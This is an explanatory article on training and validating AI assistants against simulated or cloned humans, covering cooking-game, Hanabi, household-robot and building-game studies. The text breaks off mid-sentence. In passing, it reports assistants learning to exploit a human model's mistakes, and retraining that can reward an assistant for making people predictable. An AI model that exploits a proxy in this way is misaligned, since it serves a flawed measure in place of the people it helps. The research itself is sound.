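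The additional fine-tuned simulator provides indirect evidence. It was trained on a later collection of conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, and the assistant trained with the first simulator did just as well with it (82.8 against 82.5). That makes it less likely that the assistant merely learned the first simulator's quirks. But the additional simulator is also a clone made by the same method, like the proxy human in the kitchen, and it too may be wrong about how users would reply to the new assistant.

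The design of the experiment probably kept the problem small. Each conversation opens with a real message and has a limit of five user messages, so the simulator writes at most four. If each simulated message had a 5% chance of making the conversation permanently unrealistic, about 19% of conversations with four simulated messages would go wrong, compared with 92% of those with 50. An agent that works with a user for hours is closer to the 50-message case.

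Fine-tuned simulators sometimes repeat the user's previous message, as the cloned cooks repeated a useless move. Much like Carroll and colleagues, Suh and colleagues dealt with this by adding randomness. When the simulator repeats itself, their program draws a new message and makes the choice of words a little more random with each attempt.

Fine-tuned simulators also do badly when the task is unlike their training data. All four specialized simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested had low scores on the index. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on WildChat, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues blame the models' limited ability to follow complex instructions. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to have the same difficulty, because users of a general chatbot write differently from customers with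 a specific request.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tested the simulator from Suh and colleagues on ordinary chat tasks. They counted a simulated conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of what the user wanted, ended properly, avoided obvious faults such as copying out the instructions, and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. Of the simulator's conversations, 14.1% were valid, compared with 6.7% for the best role-play model and 80.2% for real conversations. The simulator's rate was 56% when the user had one requirement and 1% when the user had seven.

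This test was harder than the simulator's original setting because the simulator also had to write the opening message. Gul and colleagues' own simulator reached 46.2%, but they trained and tested it with the same assistant. They name a wider range of assistants as a next step.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) points out, for assistants that write software, that a recorded session does not show how the user would have responded to another agent. Learning that requires recordings with more than one assistant, which Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) deliberately collected in *ConvApparel*. They had 897 people shop for clothes with an AI assistant, in 4,146 conversations. About 80% of the tasks went to a helpful assistant, and the rest went to one that was instructed to be unhelpful and confusing and had a worse product search.

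They then built simulators from only the conversations with the helpful assistant and paired them with the unhelpful one. One was a fine-tuned model, and another was a general model that received the three most similar recorded conversations as examples before each message. Much like the real shoppers, both showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations. A role-play simulator without any recordings adapted less realistically. So a simulator built from data can give sensible replies to an assistant that was not in its data, at least on average.

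The averages can hide errors in individual replies. Another language model estimated the frustration and tended to exaggerate the difference between the two assistants. In a separate test, a detector trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones gave the simulated ones an average probability of 0.004 of being human. Even a simple program using only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time.

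The unhelpful assistant was also an easy change to anticipate. People get annoyed with bad service in many settings, and a language model's pretraining data will include descriptions of it. An assistant trained against a simulator can change in less obvious ways, toward whatever the simulator wrongly rewards. Meshi and colleagues leave training an assistant with their simulators to future work.

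## How can a designer detect the problem before people are affected?

Meshi and colleagues could check their simulated shoppers against an unfamiliar assistant because they had recorded real shoppers using it. Most developers have only recordings from before their assistant existed. They can still run several checks before release, which the table lists in order of increasing effort. The last two involve people, so a few people always use the assistant before all the evidence is collected.

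| Check | What it takes | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step accuracy on held-out recordings | Minutes of computing | Whether the model has learned common behavior | Errors in rare or unrecorded situations |
| Measures of unfamiliarity | Several trained models | Where the model is guessing | Errors that all the models share |
| Closed-loop tests | A simulator and a stand-in for the person | Errors that build up, or that the assistant causes | Whether people react as the stand-in does |
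| Hand-written edge cases | Designers' time | Failures in unusual situations | Failures that nobody imagined |
| One-step accuracy with the assistant present | Some sessions with people | Where the model is wrong about people who have help | Responses to later versions of the assistant |
| Studies with people | Dozens to hundreds of participants | Whether the assistant helps | Rare failures and slow changes |

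### Accuracy on held-out recordings

One-step accuracy can reveal that a model has learned little, but an average over all situations hides errors in rare ones, as the onion example showed. A developer can find these errors by reporting the error rate separately for each kind of situation. In the onion example, this would show eight errors in 13 cases, although with so few cases the true error rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 86%. A situation that never occurs in the recordings would still have no error rate.

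A study of the card game Hanabi shows what such a breakdown can uncover. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they give each other hints about color or rank as they try to play the cards in the right order. Regular players attach extra meanings to hints. For example, a color hint often means "play this card now", and a hint about one card can mean "play a different one".

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measure how much players rely on such conventions. For every card played, they calculate the exact probability that the play would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then compare the average with how often the plays really failed:

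$$\text{convention gap} = \text{predicted failure rate} - \text{actual failure rate}.$$

In one set of games between people, players sometimes played a card they had received no hints about, right after a color hint about another card. Based on the literal content of the hints, these plays should have failed 69.6% of the time, but they failed 5.7%.

Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 two-player games from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions. The clone scored zero in every game when paired with a copy of itself. A one-step test would not have shown this failure. To study the clone's conventions, they paired it with a competent AI agent for 500 games.

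The clone had kept the most common convention but not the rarer ones. When it played its newest card right after a color hint about that card, its gap was 59.9 points, compared with 56.8 for the AI agent. The table compares the clone with the people whose games it learned from. The table's rows overlap because some cards without a hint are played after a hint about another card.

| Situation | Share of people's plays | Gap, people | Gap, clone |
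|---|---|---|---|
| Right after a color hint about another card | 1.1% | +48.9 | −5.7 |
| Right after a rank hint about another card | 0.8% | +39.9 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, no hint about it | 1.1% | +37.2 | −32.0 |
| Older card, no hint about it | 0.7% | +35.3 | −17.6 |

A negative gap means plays failed more often than the literal hints predicted. When the clone played its newest card without a hint, it failed 95.5% of the time. It had learned that people sometimes make this move, but not when they make it. These situations make up less than 4% of people's plays, so the loss would barely affect an average over all plays.

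Fukushima and Puphal found that the losses were greater in situations that were rarer in the training games. A clone of the AI agent, trained on the same amount of data, kept most of the agent's pattern, so the method was sound. But the AI partner seldom uses a hint about one card to signal another, so a person who followed that convention with this partner would often have failed too. Some of the human clone's apparent losses may come from the partner.

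The result also may not apply to the cloned proxies that researchers use to test Hanabi agents. One benchmark's proxies, which Fukushima and Puphal did not measure, learned from 147,621 games, about 87 times as many, and improved further through self-play. Fukushima and Puphal's clones of the AI agent became more faithful as the data grew from 1,858 to 20,000 games, so the benchmark's proxies may well have kept some rare conventions.

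### Signs that the model is guessing

If a clone fails in rare situations, a developer can look for states where it had little training data. The simplest way is to count similar recorded states. Another is to train several models on the same recordings, each from a different random starting point or a different sample of the data, and see where their predictions differ. The models should make similar predictions where data is plentiful, so large differences suggest that data is sparse.

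For $M$ models, a common measure of disagreement in state $s$ is

$$U(s) = \mathcal{H}\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat{\pi}_m(\cdot \mid s)\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal{H}\big(\hat{\pi}_m(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of a prediction, a measure of its uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty of the models' averaged prediction, and the second is their average individual uncertainty.

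Suppose five models estimate the probability that a person will step aside in a blocked corridor as 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.95 and 0.35. The average is 0.6 and $U$ is about 0.29 bits. If all five had estimated 0.6, the averaged prediction would be just as uncertain, but $U$ would be zero. The uncertainty would then reflect variation in how people behave, which the models can learn from data.

This check needs no new recordings, so a developer can run it in every state the assistant reaches during training. If $U$ rises as training goes on, the assistant is probably moving toward states where its simulated partner is unreliable.

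The main problem with using disagreement is that it doesn't detect mistakes the models share. If all five models predict 0.9 and the true probability is 0.3, $U$ is zero. This can easily happen when the models share input features and training data. Knott and colleagues trained groups of cloned cooks that differed only in their random starting points, and found them much less varied than a group of hand-built human models. Disagreement also gives no warning if people change their habits in a familiar state, because all the models have learned the old habit.

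### Closed-loop tests

Unlike a closed-loop test, an *offline test* replays a recording and compares the assistant's choice at each moment with what the person did.

Patel and Chernova ran both kinds of test on household robots that watch a resident's routine and move objects without being told, such as putting out a cereal bowl. They compared two published methods in three simulated households over several weeks. SLaTe-PRO predicts the next states of the home and makes the moves it predicts the resident would make. STREAK is similar but adds *continual learning*, a way of updating a model on new data without losing what it learned before.

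The closed-loop test used two simulated residents. The scripted one followed its recorded routine, skipped anything the robot had already done, and collected objects from wherever the robot had left them. The other used a language model, gpt-4o-mini, to respond to the robot's moves by accepting them, putting the object back, or taking it to where the resident needed it.

One score in these tests is

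$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

In the closed loop, $TP$ counts the moves the robot saved the resident, $FP$ the robot's moves that the resident had to undo or correct, and $FN$ the moves the resident made as usual. Patel and Chernova also report net moves saved, the moves saved minus the extra moves needed to undo the robot's work, as a percentage of the moves the resident would have made alone.

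| Method | F1, offline | F1, scripted resident | F1, language-model resident | Net moves saved, scripted | Net moves saved, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 | 16.6% | 2.1% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 | 20.3% | −159.9% |
| Language model as the robot | – | 0.310 | 0.076 | 19.5% | −174.5% |
| Patel and Chernova's own method | – | 0.452 | 0.388 | 30.8% | 17.7% |
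| Oracle that knows the routine | – | 0.651 | 0.617 | 51.3% | 44.4% |

The offline test had ranked STREAK first, but with the language-model resident, STREAK created about 160 extra moves for every 100 that the resident would have made alone. This happened even though the researchers had limited it to two moves per timestep to keep its behavior from running out of control. SLaTe-PRO saved 2.1% of moves but made the resident correct another 18.1%, so it probably did more harm than good.

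The drop in F1 overstates how much worse the models did. Even the oracle, which is given every future move, scores only 0.617 with the language-model resident, which is lower than STREAK's offline score. The oracle acts just one timestep ahead, so it cannot preempt several simultaneous moves. Both models still did badly, with SLaTe-PRO reaching 35% of the oracle's score and STREAK 0.3%.

Retraining did not solve the problem. All the learning methods retrained every five days on all past data, including the effects of the robot's own moves, and STREAK's continual learning was meant for changing routines. But the robot's mistakes become part of its later training data. Patel and Chernova tried removing from the training data the moves that the resident had rejected. With the scripted resident, this reduced net moves saved by 14.3 percentage points and increased the share of disturbed moves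 by 19.1 points. They suspect the removal made the training data even less like the situations the robot would face.

They also give a simple mathematical model of such a collapse. A robot starts with error rate $\epsilon_0$, and every error permanently raises the rate by $k$. After $(1-\epsilon_0)/k$ errors, the robot is wrong at every step. With $\epsilon_0 = 5\%$ and $k = 1\%$, that is 95 errors, which would take about 310 steps on average because the errors come increasingly often. An offline test would show a 5% error rate throughout. The model is pessimistic because the robot cannot recover.

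In this experiment, a language model simulates the resident who adapts, and nobody has checked its reactions against those of real residents. Depending on the simulated resident, STREAK either saved 20.3% of moves or added 159.9%. A real person might leave a misplaced bowl where it is, or switch the robot off on the first day. Patel and Chernova call for studies with real users to validate the simulated resident. Their results show that performance can collapse once the resident reacts, despite a good offline score, but not how large the problem would be in a real home.

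A designer can test an assistant with several different simulated users, as Suh and colleagues did when they paired chat assistants with unfamiliar simulators. An assistant that fails with any plausible simulated user deserves a closer look. Passing with all of them is weaker evidence, because they may all differ from people in the same way.

### Hand-written edge cases

A closed-loop test covers only the situations that the assistant and its stand-in happen to reach. In 2021, Knott and colleagues borrowed a remedy from software engineering, where programmers write *unit tests* that run a program on unusual inputs and check the result. For the cooking game, they wrote three classes of test:

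| Class | Example | The agent passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to states | A finished soup is standing on the counter | Picks it up and delivers it |
| Robustness to partners | The partner insists on carrying a soup along the agent's path | Moves out of the way |
| Robustness to partners, with memory | The partner stands still | Takes over the partner's tasks |

In the first class, the right action is about the same whoever the partner is. In the second, it depends on the partner, but the agent can work it out from the present state. In the third, the agent has to remember what the partner has been doing. Knott and colleagues wrote several versions of each situation with slightly different positions, because learned agents can react to such irrelevant details, and ran each test 50 times. They left out situations in which the right action was unclear.

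None of the learned agents scored above 65%. To check that the tests were reasonable, Knott and colleagues also ran a hand-built planning agent, which lists the tasks that need doing, picks one and plans a route. It scored 86% on states, 95% on partners and 75% on partners with memory. It remembers almost nothing, so an agent can probably pass many of the memory tests without using memory.

The test scores often did not rise and fall with average reward, the usual measure, which came from games with 20 human models that the agents had not trained with. Starting training games from states in human recordings raised test scores in most cases, but average reward stayed the same or fell. Training with a mix of cloned and hand-built partners raised average reward without improving test scores, probably because the 20 models were also such a mix. Training with several clones instead of one improved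 both measures.

These agents date from 2021, before Jha and colleagues trained agents on many kitchens.

The tests find only the failures that designers think of, and Knott and colleagues stress that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust. Letting a program search for the worst possible partner does not work well in a cooperative game, because that partner could stand in front of the serving area and prevent any agent from scoring. The tests also check only the assistant, not the human model it trained with. To check the model, a developer could place it in the same situations and compare its actions with what a few people say they would do.

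Edge cases are worth testing deliberately because small studies usually miss them. If a situation arises in one game out of 1,000, a study of 300 games has a 74% chance of missing it, but the situation would come up about 100 times in 100,000 games after release.

### Recordings with the assistant present

The most direct way to check a human model is to have some people work with the assistant and measure the model's one-step accuracy on those sessions. Carroll and colleagues measured this accuracy only across all their agents combined. Measuring it separately for each assistant would show whether the model is least accurate with the assistant that trained against it, as would be expected from model exploitation.

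Splitting the results by situation can also show what kind of shift has occurred. In the onion example, suppose the overall error has risen to 19.4% in the new sessions, but the error rates for a clear counter and for one with an onion on it have not changed. Then people have kept their habits, and only the frequency of each situation has changed. If the error with a clear counter has instead risen from 2% to 10%, people are probably behaving differently in a situation the model used to predict well.

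A large shift shows up quickly when people play with the assistant. In one game of 400 timesteps, the onion would be on the counter for about 120 timesteps, compared with 13 or 14 cases in the whole held-out set. But several people should play, because one person's successive moves are not independent evidence.

The same sessions give the assistant's real score, which the developer can compare with its score with the human model. But the results apply only to that version of the assistant, because further training with the model can lead it into new situations, and the developer then has to record new sessions. Before there is an assistant to test, a human helper can take its place, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' building sessions.

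### Studies with people

Only studies with people can show whether an assistant leaves them better off. People differ so much that these studies need many participants, which makes them expensive. Knott and colleagues turned to unit tests after finding that results from preliminary games with people were too noisy to be informative without a huge sample.

The number of people needed to compare two assistants depends heavily on the study's design. Suppose scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 40 points, and one assistant is truly 10 points better than the other. If each person plays with only one assistant, the study needs about 250 people per assistant for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If everyone plays with both, and a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the study needs about 50 people in total.

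*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports a study of the second kind. Each of the 40 participants played one-minute games with seven agents on five floor plans, without knowing which agent was which. The researchers recorded scores, counted collisions per delivery, and asked participants to rate how well they and the agent worked together. Measures like collisions and ratings can reveal that people are working around an assistant even when the score looks good.

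Each participant in that study played for 35 minutes in total, which is too short to show whether people come to depend on an assistant or adopt new goals because of it. The study's 1,400 games are also too few to show most kinds of rare failure. Developers who want to detect these problems have to keep monitoring for them after release.

### Do proxy humans rank assistants as people do?

Because studies with people are expensive, developers usually compare many assistants using a cloned proxy and test at most a few with people. This works if the proxy ranks the assistants correctly, even if its scores are wrong. Few studies of the cooking game report results with both the proxy and people, and those that do only partly support the practice.

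In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) tested their own agent, IAD, and the earlier HiPT with a clone and then with 24 people. Both agents learn a set of skills and switch between them to suit the partner.

| Floor plan | HiPT, clone | IAD, clone | IAD's advantage, clone | HiPT, people | IAD, people | IAD's advantage, people |
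|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93 | 149 | 60% | 80 | 118 | 48% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 | 124 | 88% | 136 | 198 | 46% |
| Coordination Ring | 78 | 97 | 26% | 46 | 60 | 30% |
| Counter Circuit | 35 | 44 | 25% | 40 | 63 | 58% |
| Forced Coordination | 25 | 35 | 41% | 20 | 35 | 75% |

IAD scored highest on all five floor plans with both the clone and people, and its total score was 51% higher than HiPT's with the clone and 47% higher with people. But the clone poorly predicted the size of IAD's advantage with people on individual floor plans. The advantage with the clone was largest in Asymmetric Advantages and smallest in Counter Circuit, while the advantage with people was largest in Forced Coordination. The paper's text gives the advantage with people as 22% to 47%, which does not match its own scores.

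Two agents are also too few to test a ranking. In tests with the clone, a third agent, trained by Strouse and colleagues' method with self-play agents saved at different stages, had ranked above HiPT on every floor plan. Ahmad and colleagues left it out of the study with people to keep the sessions short, so it is unknown whether it would also have come second with people.

The state-blocking study compared more agents, seven in all. The agent it proposed scored highest on all five floor plans, both with a cloned proxy and with the 40 participants. The proxy would therefore have led a developer to the right choice, but agreement on the best agent is little evidence that the proxy ranked the other six correctly.

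Testing agents with unfamiliar AI partners is cheaper than testing them with people, but the results can be misleading. The same paper paired agents with partners trained by the same method from a different random start. In this test, the agent trained on many kitchens beat E3T, the self-play method with a partly random partner, by 175 to 98 in Coordination Ring and by 52 to 38 in Counter Circuit. However, Jha and colleagues' participants had scored higher with E3T on both floor plans. The two research groups trained their agents differently, so this is only a hint that the rankings can reverse.

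These comparisons also leave out agents trained with a cloned human. A proxy is most likely to give misleading results for those agents, because they can learn to exploit the clone's mistakes. IAD, HiPT and the state-blocking agent all trained without a clone. Carroll and colleagues' agent did train with one, and it ranked first with both the proxy and people, but its lead was smaller with people.

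## Do better data or better models of people solve it?

If a human model mispredicts how people behave with an assistant, a developer can record people working with the assistant and refit the model. The developer can also build general knowledge about people into the model, such as the assumption that they pursue goals, so that it predicts sensibly in situations where it has no recordings.

### Recording people with the current assistant

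Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (*dataset aggregation*) to collect the missing data. First, an expert does the task, and a model learns to imitate the expert from the recording. In each later round, the model does the task, the expert gives the action they would have taken in each state the model reached, and the model trains again on the data from all rounds.

Ross and colleagues tried this on a kart-racing game with a human expert. A copy that learned only from the expert's laps kept falling off the track, and extra laps didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. Each round of DAgger added one lap, or about 1,000 game images. The copy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., a copy that learned only from the expert often got stuck against an obstacle, much like the cloned cooks. The expert always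 jumped from farther away, so the recordings did not show how to get free. Copies trained with DAgger learned this in later rounds.

Their guarantee replaces the $T^2$ of the compounding-error bound with a factor that is often much smaller:

$$K(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; K(\pi_H) + u T \epsilon_N + O(1).$$

As before, $K$ is the expected total cost and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to it. $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single candidate copy could reach on the states from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with the length of the task. The guarantee holds for at least one of the copies from the $N$ rounds. If no candidate can predict people well, $\epsilon_N$ stays high no matter how many rounds are run.

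The proof requires on the order of $uT$ rounds. With $T = 400$ and $u = 5$, that is 2,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, although 15 were enough for the kart. The proof also requires a *strongly convex* loss, one that curves upward at some minimum rate in every direction, and a neural network's loss generally isn't strongly convex.

For an assistant, the developer can run a similar loop with people as the partners:

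1. Fit a human model to the available recordings.
2. Train an assistant against the model.
3. Record people working with this assistant.
4. Add the new recordings to the old ones, refit the model and return to step 2.

This differs from DAgger in that people act for themselves in step 3. The recordings therefore cover the states that people reach with the assistant, but not the states that the model reaches through its own mistakes in the simulator. For those, the developer would still have to ask people what they would do.

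Part of Ross and colleagues' proof carries over to the loop, because it does not depend on why the states change from round to round. Let $\hat{\pi}_i$ be the human model in round $i$, and let $\ell_i$ be the average loss on people's sessions with the assistant trained against it. Then, for a strongly convex loss,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\hat{\pi}_i) \;\le\; \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi) + r_N,$$

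where $r_N$ shrinks toward zero as the rounds add up. In at least one round, therefore, the model predicts people with its own assistant almost as well as the best single model would have done across all the sessions. This limits how far the model can overrate the assistant it helped to train, which is the danger in model exploitation.

Better data are hard to collect. In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program that answered for 5,000 states in each of 20 rounds. A person who needed two seconds per answer would take about 56 hours. Recording people as they play avoids the questions, but every round needs new sessions and a newly trained assistant, and people have to work with the flawed assistants of the early rounds. A household robot's mistakes may also last, whereas a kart that falls off the track is put back in the middle. Refitting doesn't guarantee improvement either.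 Patel and Chernova's robots retrained every five days and still made extra work.

### Mistakes that the loop never records

The loop corrects a model that is too optimistic more reliably than one that is too pessimistic. In the corridor example, pushing through saves 3 timesteps if the person steps aside and loses 6 if they don't. If the model gives probability $p$ to stepping aside, the expected gain is $3p - 6(1-p) = 9p - 6$, so the assistant pushes through when $p$ is above two thirds.

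Suppose the model predicts a 0.9 chance that people will move, but the true chance is 0.3. The assistant pushes through, and the recordings show that most people stay put. Refitting after this one round of bad experiences corrects the error, so the assistant then waits.

Now suppose the model predicts 0.3 and the truth is 0.9. The assistant waits, so it never blocks anyone's way, and the recordings contain nothing that could correct the model. The team loses 2.1 timesteps at every such meeting in every round. In the earlier inequality, the loop shrinks the bracketed term for how much the model overrates the chosen assistant, but not the one for how much it underrates a better assistant.

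To find such errors, a developer has to record people working with assistants that the model does not recommend, such as human helpers or versions of the assistant that sometimes try other actions. Some of these people will get worse help than the developer could have given them.

### When repeated retraining settles

Each new assistant changes the data that the next human model learns from. This does little harm if people's habits are fixed and the model can represent them exactly, because the same model is then the best fit whatever the assistant does. Repeated retraining settles on that model once the recordings cover the relevant states. If the model leaves something out or people change their habits, the model can keep changing with each round of retraining.

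Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that influence what they predict. A bank that expects an applicant to default, for example, may charge a high interest rate that makes default more likely. To apply their analysis here, let $w$ be the parameters of the human model and $\mathcal{D}(w)$ the distribution of the data that people produce with the resulting assistant. A developer who always refits to the latest data computes

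$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(w_t)}\big[\ell(z; w)\big],$$

where $z$ is a recorded example and $\ell$ is the loss. A model is *stable* if this step returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\frac{\sigma \beta}{\kappa} < 1.$$

$\sigma$ limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change with the data or the parameters, and $\kappa$ is the minimum rate at which the loss curves upward. In words, people must not change their behavior too much when the model changes. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\sigma\beta/\kappa$. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold, but if it is 0.9, more than a third may remain.

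Retraining may never settle if one of these conditions fails. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that fits a household robot well. Suppose a resident always fetches a bowl for breakfast. The robot learns this and puts the bowl out, so the resident stops fetching it. In the new recordings, the resident never fetches a bowl, so after retraining the robot stops putting it out, and the resident starts fetching it again. The predicted probability that the resident will fetch a bowl alternates between 1 and 0 without end.

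If the developer keeps all past recordings, as in DAgger, the prediction settles near one half. But if the robot acts whenever the prediction is at least one half, its behavior keeps switching, because each new week of data moves the prediction across that threshold. A better solution is to tell the model whether the bowl is already out. The rule "fetch the bowl if it isn't out" fits every week's data, as long as the developer keeps the old recordings in which the bowl wasn't out.

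A best response can switch just as abruptly. In the corridor, the assistant waits if the model predicts 0.66 and pushes through if it predicts 0.67. No finite $\sigma$ allows for such a jump, so the theorem doesn't apply to an assistant that always takes the best-looking action. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most earlier convergence results also rely on this limit on sensitivity. A developer could smooth out the jump by making the assistant choose more randomly when two options look almost equally good, but it would then sometimes choose the worse option.

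The theory has other limits. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining has no guarantee if any one of the three assumptions fails, though *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some non-convex losses under a slightly different assumption about how the data respond. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, which excludes people who learn over time or lose a skill while they rely on an assistant. The number of recordings their proof requires per round grows exponentially with the number of values in each example. For the cloned cooks, with 64 inputs and one action, halving the allowed error would multiply the number of recordings by $2^{65}$.

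Even a stable model may not be the best one. In another example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a resident eats breakfast in the kitchen with probability $0.7 + 0.25(q - 0.5)$, where $q$ is the robot's predicted probability. The prediction could affect the resident's choice if a robot that expects them in the kitchen lays the table there, which attracts them. Starting from $q = 0.5$, repeated retraining moves the prediction to 0.7, 0.75 and 0.7625, and it settles at about 0.767, where it equals the actual probability.

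A prediction of 0.9 would have a lower average squared error, 0.170 against 0.179, even though the resident would then eat in the kitchen only 80% of the time. The error is lower because the prediction makes the resident's behavior less random. A developer who minimizes prediction error over the whole loop can therefore reward an assistant for making people predictable. The error does not measure whether the resident enjoys breakfast in the kitchen.

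### Models that assume people pursue goals

More recordings can only help in states that people reach with some assistant. To predict elsewhere, a model needs assumptions about people. A common one is that people usually choose actions that serve their goals but sometimes make mistakes. In symbols,

$$\hat{\pi}_H(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\lambda Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda Q(s,a')}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ is how consistently they pick the better action. Researchers call this *Boltzmann rationality*. At $\lambda = 0$ the model guesses evenly, and at very large values it always predicts the best action.

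Suppose nobody in the recordings ever had an onion on the counter beside them. A cloned network has to extrapolate from other states to predict what they would do, but a goal-based model can calculate that taking the onion saves, say, four timesteps compared with walking to the onion supply. If the reward is one point per timestep saved and $\lambda = 0.5$, the model gives taking the onion a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$ when the only alternative is to walk. The developer can estimate $\lambda$ from familiar states and use it in new ones.

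The assumption can also be wrong. The person might leave the onion because they think their partner has a plan for it. The model has only $\lambda$ to adjust, so it cannot learn this from any amount of data. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) argue more generally in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that simple models built on such assumptions depend on getting them right and take a lot of engineering.

People also fall far short of optimal play in mundane ways. In the cooking game, Yang and colleagues report that people stand still in around 55% of timesteps because the game runs so fast, whereas a skilled self-play agent never waits. In the building game, Laidlaw and colleagues trained two human models to build well without using any recordings of people. After three minutes, the models had completed 79% and 82% of the house, compared with 25% for people. An assistant trained with either model would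 learn to work with a partner who builds much faster than people do.

### Starting from skilled play

Yang and colleagues used skilled play as a starting point for cloning rather than as the model itself. An ordinary clone starts as a network with random settings, which in effect assumes that people act at random until the data show otherwise. Their network first learned to cook through self-play in kitchens drawn from about ten trillion possible ones. It was then trained further on recordings of people, so the data only had to teach it how people differ from a good cook.

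They tested this with a simulated person whose settings they had partly fitted to real play. The simulated person played one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens, and they trained on half of the data. Their networks took the full game state as input instead of a short list of hand-chosen features, so that one model could work in any kitchen.

On five test kitchens, an ordinary clone delivered no soups when paired with itself, while the clones that started from skilled play scored much closer to the simulated person. Yet all the clones had almost identical cross-entropy. The ordinary clone had kept its loss low mainly by putting too much probability on waiting, the most common action. A developer comparing the clones on one-step accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the ones that started from skilled play.

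Yang and colleagues then trained assistants against each model. The assistants trained with the improved clones scored highest with the simulated person in almost all of the test kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins. An assistant trained with the ordinary clone did worse than a self-play agent. So training with a poor human model can be worse than training without one, at least when the network has to learn the whole game from so little data.

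The test did not involve real people, and the simulated person did not adapt to the assistant. Skilled play also may not be the right default in unfamiliar states. In states the recordings don't cover, the clone will probably act much like the self-play agent it started from, so an assistant that leads it into those states is partly training with a self-play partner again. Such a partner is better than one that stands still, but it can teach the assistant routines that people don't share.

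A more recent method addresses variation in how one person acts in the same situation. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) used a vision-language model to describe, from recordings, what distinguished each player's behavior. A second network learned to produce a compressed version of such a description from recent play. The cloned policy receives the current state and this compressed description, which the program updates at fixed intervals.

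In Cramped Room, the new clone and a proxy human scored 151.8 on average, compared with 115.8 for a clone of the same design without descriptions. In Asymmetric Advantages, the scores were 227.6 and 215.8. Trivedi and colleagues call this better coordination, but a higher score doesn't prove that the clone is more like a person. In a robot-arm task, even a clone with random numbers in place of the descriptions succeeded more often than the one without descriptions, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with the content of the descriptions.

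### Eighteen building sessions

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several of these ideas together in a building game and ended by testing with real people. The person sees a transparent outline of a house and builds it from ten kinds of block in a small three-dimensional grid. The assistant can't see the outline and has to infer the house from what the person does. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, too many for the assistant to learn them all. Both players gain a point for each correct block placed or removed and lose a point for each wrong one.

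Half of the 18 sessions with five people described earlier included a human helper. The helper could not see the outline either, and the two players communicated only by watching each other. Laidlaw and colleagues fitted one clone to the solo sessions, one to the sessions with a helper, and one to all 18.

The table gives each model's cross-entropy on people's actions and how much of a house it completed when building alone.

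| Builder | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with a helper | Built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of the solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone of the sessions with a helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone of all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone of all sessions, with search | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
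| People | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The solo clone's one-step accuracy barely dropped when people had a helper, but building alone, it completed only 58% of the house in 20 minutes, while people completed 95%. The clone had no assistant, so a new partner can't explain this gap. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the slow building to compounding errors. The clone trained on sessions with a helper did better even when it built alone, perhaps because those sessions took people into more varied states. However, the researchers also trained it for longer, with 80 passes through its data instead of 30.

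One of their side experiments recalls the car that learned to repeat its last action. When they removed the previous action from the inputs of the clone trained on all sessions, its cross-entropy on people building alone rose from 1.89 to 2.40, but it still built 71% of the house in 20 minutes. The previous action had greatly helped the clone predict the next one but had not helped it build.

### Adding search to the clone

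Their remedy for the slow building was piKL, a method that Jacob and colleagues published in 2022. It combines a clone with a search for actions that earn reward. For each move of the simulated person, it works roughly like this:

1. The clone gives every possible action a probability.
2. A tree search tries out sequences of actions in the simulator. It favors actions that have earned reward so far and actions that the clone considers likely.
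3. Because the simulated person knows the house, the program can score every block along the way.
4. After many simulations, the model picks its action according to how often the search chose each one.

In step 2, the search picks the action with the highest value of

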